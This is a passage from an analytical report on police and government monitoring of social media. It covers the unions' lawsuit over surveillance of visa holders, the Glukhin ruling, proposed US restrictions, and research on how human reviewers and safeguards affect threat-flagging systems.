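4. **No imminent harm to a member:** The unions' surveys give totals without showing what any one person wanted to say or had reason to fear. Most of the UAW members who changed their behaviour were citizens, whom the alleged programme does not target. Of the 23 anonymous members the unions describe, only two had applications pending, and the complaint names no one who lost a benefit through these checks.
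5. **No clear cause:** Under *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people who sue several agencies must connect each harm to something a particular agency did.
6. **Not union business:** A union may sue for its members only over interests that relate to its purpose, and these unions exist to represent people at work.
7. **No harm to the unions themselves:** They chose to spend money on an immigration lawyer and on training. Their members mostly stopped posting about Donald Trump and Israel, which doesn't prevent a union from bargaining over pay.

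The third argument is the most awkward for the unions. The government cites the Massachusetts findings to show that officials did not use surveillance technology or a screening programme to find the three green card holders whose arrests the unions describe. It also says the Associated Press wrongly reported that officials would review every visa holder's accounts. If the government is right, some students feared a programme larger than the real one.

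But officials helped to create that impression. EFF's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes government statements that "EVERYONE" is under surveillance and that tens of thousands more visa revocations would follow. The government's lawyers may have described the monitoring more accurately than its spokespeople did, but the unions could still object to the threats, since they argue that a threat meant to silence people is itself an injury.

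### The unions' reply and the October ruling

On immigration law, the unions replied that they were challenging surveillance, which happens before any deportation begins. They cited a 1999 Supreme Court decision that mentions surveillance of a suspect as something people may still challenge in an ordinary court. The appeals court that covers New York has also let noncitizens contest their detention in ordinary courts. The appeals court that covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania read the law more strictly in January 2026, so the unions might have faced more difficulty if they had sued in Philadelphia.

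The unions distinguished *Laird* by arguing that the army had watched people without regard to their views, and that its critics could point only to possible misuse later. The first point is weak, because the army mostly followed political protest. The second is stronger, because here the government had announced what it would do to people whose opinions it disliked and then publicly did it to some of them. The unions say the test is whether the government's actions would deter "a person of ordinary firmness", so it doesn't matter if some members are unusually nervous.

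They also listed injuries that do not depend on anyone falling silent, such as singling people out for their views and making visa applicants disclose their account names, which ends their anonymity online. They added that members lose the chance to hear colleagues who have stopped speaking.

On 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case. He concluded that the unions have standing both for their members and for themselves, and that his court has jurisdiction (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*). Femia (2026), in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, calls this the unions' first major ruling.

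At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would be enough to bring the case, so the ruling does not decide who is right. The unions still have to prove that there is a coordinated programme, that it selects people by viewpoint and that it causes the silence they describe. The government can contest each point with evidence, and can raise standing again if the unions' evidence is weak. The most useful result for outsiders may be the documents that the government has to hand over, which could show how much of the work AI does.

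The case also gives governments an incentive to monitor quietly. The unions could describe their injury in detail because officials had boasted about the monitoring. If the government had read the same accounts quietly, it would have frightened fewer people, but those it did harm would have found it much harder to sue.

### Suits by ICE's critics

David Streever, whom ICE officers tracked down over a critical email, can get into court more easily than the unions. He doesn't have to prove that anyone was watching him, because the officers came to his door. He still has to show that they came because of his opinions and not because they honestly saw a threat.

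People who challenge a subpoena for their account details know exactly what the government wants. But Homeland Security has repeatedly withdrawn its subpoena after the user went to court, which usually leaves the judge with nothing to decide. The user stays anonymous, and the department avoids a ruling that would bind it in later cases. These withdrawals don't help other users who can't find a lawyer before the platform's deadline.

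### A cardboard figure on the Moscow metro

In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a jailed protester. The figure held a banner about Kotov's case. During routine internet monitoring, police found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel and took screenshots. They identified Glukhin and arrested him in the metro a week after the journey. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration.

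In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to free expression and private life. Glukhin believed that the police had used facial recognition to identify him from pictures and then to find him through the metro's cameras. He couldn't prove this, but the court accepted his account because Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology, the government did not deny his claim, and nothing else explained how the police had found him so quickly.

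In *Clapper*, the American judges counted the lack of proof against the people who sued, while the European judges counted it against the state, which had kept no records. The European approach seems fairer where only the police could have kept the proof, though it carries some risk of blaming the police for something they did not do.

The court objected mainly to the use of a technology as intrusive as facial recognition against a peaceful protester who endangered nobody. It accepted that facial recognition might be justified for serious crimes, and its judgment does not forbid the police to read public channels. The ruling did little to restrain Russia, which had left the court's system in 2022 and had passed a law against carrying out the court's recent judgments. It matters more for the 46 countries that remain in the system.

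### Proposals to restrict monitoring in the United States

Most American proposals restrict one step in the process and leave the police free to read posts. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not vote on it that year. The House version exempts data that people chose to make public, if the seller obtained the data without breaking the platform's terms. It could therefore affect a vendor that scraped profiles through fake accounts, but a vendor with the platform's permission could keep selling the same posts.

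The Biden administration opposed the bill because foreign governments and private companies would still be able to buy the information it barred American investigators from buying. That is true, but the Constitution restrains the American government because it can arrest Dan at home, which a foreign government can't do.

The ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which Senator Edward Markey and other Democrats introduced in February 2026, would ban immigration agencies from using facial recognition. The ban would make it harder to identify protesters from photographs, but also harder to identify a masked or anonymous person who had really threatened an officer. It would not help people like Gonyea who post under their own names.

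More than 20 cities have adopted laws that require the city council to approve surveillance technology before the police use it, and campaigners want others to follow. Police often object that publishing the details helps criminals avoid detection, which may be true of search terms but is hardly true of the fact that a city owns the software. A bigger problem is that approval may change little. Boston has had such a law since 2021, but its police still had no finished policy on social media in May 2026.

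Another approach is to require suspicion of a crime before the police record what a named person says. A federal regulation already does this for many intelligence databases that state and local police run with federal money. Officers may add a person only if they reasonably suspect criminal conduct, and may record political views only if they relate directly to that conduct. Congress could apply the same rule to every agency that collects public posts, and protect noncitizens as well as citizens.

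Police often read posts to find out whom to suspect. In 2011, for example, they had no suspect before reading the messages about attacks on Oxford Street. A rule on keeping posts would suit this work better than a rule on reading them. Officers could search for planned violence, but would have to delete a post within days unless it gave them reason to suspect its author. They could not connect harmless remarks made over several years, and might occasionally miss an attacker whose intentions only became clear that way. Someone would also have to check that officers deleted the posts and that vendors did not keep a copy for them.

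## Human review and other checks before forwarding

A rule that officers must delete harmless posts within days works only if someone can tell which posts are harmless. In most systems, a human reviewer makes that judgment.

The classifier in the worked example flags 90 real threats and 10,000 harmless posts a day. Suppose a reviewer keeps 90% of the real threats and rejects 95% of the false flags. The police then get 81 real threats and 500 harmless posts, so precision rises from 0.9% to

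81 / (81 + 500) ≈ 14%.

Human review is a great improvement for the 9,500 people a day whose harmless posts are not forwarded. But six in seven of the posts that reach the police are still harmless, which adds up to more than 180,000 a year. To raise precision to 50%, the reviewer would have to reject over 99% of the false flags.

Reviewers differ, and the same reviewer gets worse late in a shift. The percentages below are invented.

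| Reviewer | Keeps real threats | Rejects false flags | Real threats forwarded | Harmless posts forwarded | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 95% | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| Tired or hurried | 80% | 85% | 72 | 1,500 | 5% |
| Trusts the software | 98% | 50% | 88 | 5,000 | 2% |
| No longer expects threats | 50% | 97% | 45 | 300 | 13% |
| Three careful people, by majority vote | 97% | 99.3% | 87 | 73 | 55% |

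The reviewer who no longer expects threats has almost the same precision as the careful one, but misses half of the real threats. An agency that published only its precision would hide this. The vote's excellent calculated result depends on the assumption that the three people make unrelated mistakes, and voting doesn't help if they all misread the same joke.

### Time per post

Moderators in India whom Tania Chatterjee interviewed typically had to judge about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). They often chose the action that took the least time. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so they tended to remove it.

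Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) simulated a more generous arrangement in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, with each reviewer reading 100 tweets an hour and three people reading each tweet. The 10,090 daily flags in the example would then take about 38 full-time reviewers, who would cost $2.2 million a year at the study's wage of $20 an hour. The German regulators run KIVI for about €900 a month, so an agency that needs to save money will be tempted to cut spending on review.

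Even qualified reviewers let errors through when they are short of time. Lawyers at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes checking each debt case in which the defendant never replied. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), law students rechecked 188 cases that the court had approved, spending about 14 minutes on each. The court should have rejected 4% of the claims and reduced the amount in 10%. The sample contains only approved cases, so it can't show how many bad claims the lawyers caught, or whether more time would have helped them catch the rest.

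### Threats that hardly ever appear

People who search for something rare tend to miss it. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students sorted pictures of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting increases errors when the typical voter is usually wrong.

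In the threat example, fewer than 1% of the flagged posts are real threats. A threat in plain words may be easier to spot than a cancerous cell, so the students' figures don't apply directly, but the danger is similar.

Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the cells to be labelled were cancerous. Some people also got practice items with feedback. Those whose practice items were half cancerous missed fewer cancerous cells than those whose practice items matched the 20% rate, but they raised more false alarms. A threat desk could mix known threats into its queue in the same way. But if this made a reviewer keep 95% of the real threats and reject only 90% of the false flags, the police would get four or five more threats and 500 more harmless posts a day.

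A better result came from asking people how likely each cell was to be cancerous, averaging nine answers and correcting the average *p* to a new value *q*:

ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *α* ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *β*

The researchers chose *α* and *β* to fit items whose answers they knew. For example, if *α* is 1 and *β* is 1.1, an average of 30% becomes 56%, so a cell the group would have judged non-cancerous is counted as cancerous. With this correction, the group missed about 9% of cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others. A threat desk that did as well would reach a precision of 21%, but it would need over 110 reviewers, each reading 100 posts an hour. It would also need posts with known answers, but the coders who labelled posts for Chen and colleagues often disagreed about which were threats.

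### Trusting the software too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it (*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)). For example, London police who checked the matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were (cited in Green, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021)).

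In *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. They caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors in applying the written rules for what counted. Deciding whether Dan's post is a threat is much more like applying a rule than spotting a wrong digit. People who were sceptical of AI did better, and offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no difference.

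Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They made fewer corrections, both justified and unjustified, and were no less accurate overall. Chatterjee's moderators also avoided extra steps, so it matters which decision takes more work. If a reviewer has to write a paragraph to dismiss a flag but can forward it with one click, the police will get more harmless posts. If the paragraph is required for forwarding instead, the police should get fewer harmless posts but also miss some threats.

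*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to software, and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. But the London police trusted the matches too much even though they had a stake in the result.

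In one of the largest tests with professionals, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 people who worked in recruitment or banking in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Some had no AI advice, some had advice that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice that favoured men and Germans.

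Participants chose the applicant the AI recommended only about 55% of the time, even when it rated that applicant much higher, and they followed the biased advice as readily as the fair advice. Yet the biased advice still affected their choices: participants without AI favoured women, while those with the biased AI favoured men. A reviewer who often overrules a threat classifier could likewise still adopt its bias against African American English. The EU Policy Lab (2025) warns in its own summary of the experiment that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

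### Reviewers with a language model

A language model can give a reviewer reasons as well as a score. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), 450 people in Germany each reviewed 12 posts, two of them illegal, and chose which law an illegal post had broken. One group saw a single AI recommendation with a short reason, and another saw arguments for and against applying several laws. The researchers deliberately made the AI's advice incorrect for one of the two illegal posts.

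| | One recommendation | Arguments for and against several |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

On these figures, a single recommendation gives better results only if the AI is wrong less than about 14% of the time. In the threat example, 99% of flags are wrong, so showing reviewers arguments on both sides looks better. But the researchers excluded people who reported harmless posts, and that is the mistake a threat desk most needs to reduce. The participants also took several minutes per post, far longer than Chatterjee's moderators had.

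Seeing an automated system's evidence seems to help people more than seeing its verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. On the 280 sentences where the checking software had the lowest confidence, showing people its search results and quotations raised their accuracy. Adding its reasoning, verdict or confidence did not reliably help. On 122 hard questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two best answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points when the model was right and made no clear difference when it was wrong.

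The most encouraging result comes from the Los Angeles court project, for which Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and quotes the passage it relies on. The 66 law students in the trial were 6% more accurate and 26% faster with it. The method suits debt cases because a quotation can settle whether a contract is in the file. Quoting Dan's post can't establish whether he meant it, so a threat reviewer would get more from the rest of the conversation and the best argument for a harmless reading. The software could also hide its score until the reviewer has made a first decision, a method that Green considers promising.

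Software can also save reviewers' time by handling the easy cases alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the software did this and people rated only the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences. The combination was 89.3% accurate, against 87.7% for the software alone and 80.6% for a majority vote of people. At a threat desk, it would be safer to let the software dismiss flags on its own but never forward them, because officers could otherwise visit someone over a post that no reviewer had read.

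### A careful reviewer told to find critics

Human review reduces mistakes, but it makes the system more dangerous when the instruction is to find criticism of the government, because careful reviewers identify that criticism more accurately. With the same error rates, the classifier for such criticism flags 90,000 critical posts a day and 9,900 others. The careful reviewer keeps 81,000 of the critical posts and 495 of the others, which raises the precision of the list from 90% to 99.4%.

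A reviewer who can overrule the software may not be able to overrule the person who wrote its instructions. The reviewer could refuse to follow them, but few employees do. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The researchers interviewed only 13 people, all volunteers, but the analyst at Kennesaw State who set up searches for protesters was also doing what her supervisors wanted.

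Green collected 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, and an agency can technically comply with them by having someone click "approve". Fourteen stress human discretion. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green argues that such policies make flawed systems look safe and shift the blame onto junior staff. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although by the chief's own account the software was wrong 96% of the time.

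Green would require an agency to justify the whole system in public, test whether people can oversee it, and get approval from an elected body before using it. The agency and the elected body would at least have to consider whether anyone should be looking for critics at all. The tests would have to continue after approval, because results from the first few months can mislead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits.

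### Limits on what the system keeps

Some safeguards work by reducing what anyone could misuse later.

**Reporting only totals** prevents lists of names. The WHO's EARS platform reported only totals, though it had no need to find anyone. This safeguard fails when a total is so small that it identifies someone, such as one complaint from a street with three houses. The usual remedy is to withhold small totals.

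**Hiding names until a reviewer has decided** stops the reviewer from judging the author instead of the post. In principle, it also keeps the 9,500 people whose posts the reviewer rejects anonymous. Tonneau and colleagues published their research data without the text of tweets and with scrambled account names, but kept each tweet's identification number so that other researchers could retrieve the text. That is reasonable for research, but anyone who can look up the tweet can usually see who wrote it. A police system would have to hide that number too, and searching for a distinctive sentence from the post might still reveal the author. Hiding names also deprives the reviewer of useful context, such as the fact that the author is a comedian.

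**Short retention periods** prevent old posts from being used for new purposes, unless a vendor or another agency has a copy. An auditor could test this safeguard by planting a made-up post, waiting until its deletion date and then searching for it in every system that received it.

Access logs record who searched for whom. If someone reviews them, they can expose an officer who looks up a former partner. They do little against a search ordered by a manager, because the log will show an employee doing her job. Boston's intelligence centre has no central audit trail, so it can't offer even the limited protection against personal misuse.

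Unlike the other measures, deletion can't be undone. A new police chief could switch off the logging or reveal the names, but not recover a post that no longer exists anywhere. Technical safeguards can't determine whether a search is justified, though, so someone has to make and enforce rules about that.

### Rules about who decides

**A narrow written category** might cover only "a stated intention to injure a person or damage a building". Dan's "Somebody should burn the place down" states no intention, so a reviewer could reject it without guessing at his mood. Detailed rules also made models flag fewer posts in tests by Majumdar and colleagues. The category fails if a manager can quietly widen it, as Social Sentinel's customers did with their keyword lists, so someone outside the team should have to approve any change.

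Forwarding only posts that suggest imminent harm prevents visits over old or vague remarks. This rule can miss an attacker who plans slowly, and officials can interpret "imminent" too broadly. The EU's duty to report threats to life has produced few reports in Germany, but that doesn't show how many real threats went unreported.

**An independent body between the software and the police** keeps the police from reading everything the software flags. This safeguard fails if the body measures its success by how many posts it forwards. Germany's media regulators fill this role, but they publish too little to show how much the separation achieves. A fair test would give the same flagged posts to police and independent reviewers and compare what each group forwards.

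**Notice and appeal** let Dan explain what he meant. But Green points out that a right to ask for review puts the work on people who have already suffered the harm. Notice can also warn a real attacker, so it may have to come later. If the police wrote to all 500 harmless people a day, the letters would frighten many of them, so notice works better in a system that seldom makes mistakes.

**Published counts** let outsiders notice when a system grows or changes its targets. They mislead if the agency picks flattering ones, such as the Uttar Pradesh police's total of lives saved. A useful set would include flags, rejections, referrals, visits and the number of visits that proved unnecessary. Missed threats are harder to count. The careful reviewer's 9,509 rejected flags contain nine real threats, so checking 1,000 of them at random would find about one.

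**Outside audits** can solve that problem by planting known threats in the queue and counting how many the reviewers keep. Auditors can also read every past version of the software's instructions. Audits fail if the agency is free to ignore them, as the RCMP was when Canada's Privacy Commissioner asked it to limit its sources.

### Platform rules on surveillance

Platforms can cut off a whole product's access to their data, as they did with Geofeedia. In March 2017, Facebook banned developers from using Facebook or Instagram data to provide surveillance tools, and Twitter had a similar rule.

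These rules depend on what the platform counts as surveillance. In 2020, The Intercept reported that Dataminr, an official Twitter partner, had sent alerts to police based on tweets about protests over the murder of George Floyd. The companies denied that this broke the rules, since Dataminr presented its product as a news alert service. Protesters whose tweets reached the police might still have considered it surveillance.

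A platform has a financial interest in selling its data, and a new owner can change its rules. A strict ban on monitoring could also block crisis services along with police. Platform rules are therefore most useful as a backup to limits that bind the authorities themselves.

### A suicide-risk service and a pothole service

Neither service needs every safeguard. The table gives what seems the least that each could responsibly run with.

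| | Suicide-risk service | Pothole service |
|---|---|---|
| Posts it reads | Public posts on a platform that tells users about the service and lets them opt out | Only posts that people send to the council's account |
| Category | The writer's own, current and apparently sincere wish or plan to die | A damaged road and its location |
| Review | A trained crisis worker reads every flag, with the conversation but without the name | None before an inspector looks at the road |
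| Recipient | The crisis service, which calls emergency services only if someone's life seems in immediate danger | The road department |
| Names | Hidden until the crisis worker decides to act | Deleted once the software has the location |
| Storage | Rejected flags for one day; other cases under the rules for health records | The location, until the repair |
| Later checks | Notice to the person, a way to complain, planted test posts, and published counts that include unnecessary visits | Published repair times and a yearly check for stored names |

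The suicide-risk service needs human review because missed cases and false alarms can both do grave harm. If one flag in thirteen is sincere, as in the study of teenagers' phones by Bloom and colleagues, about 77 of every 1,000 flags are sincere. The careful reviewer would keep 69 of those and 46 of the others, a precision of 60%. Sending those 46 people a kind message and a helpline number does little harm, but sending the police to their homes could do a lot. The crisis worker should therefore offer help even when in doubt, but call the police only when fairly sure.

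Human review of pothole posts would do little for the roads, because a wrong flag only sends a crew on a short, unnecessary drive, and another driver will probably report any hole the software misses. It would also mean paying staff to read what residents think of the council. The repair crew doesn't need to know who complained, so the software can delete the names once it has replied to ask for any missing location. The department then has no list of complainers to hand over if the police ask for one.

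The pothole service would overlook a threat against the road crew in a complaint. The council could add a category for threats, but it would then be running a threat-monitoring service and would need the reviewers and outside checks that such a service requires.
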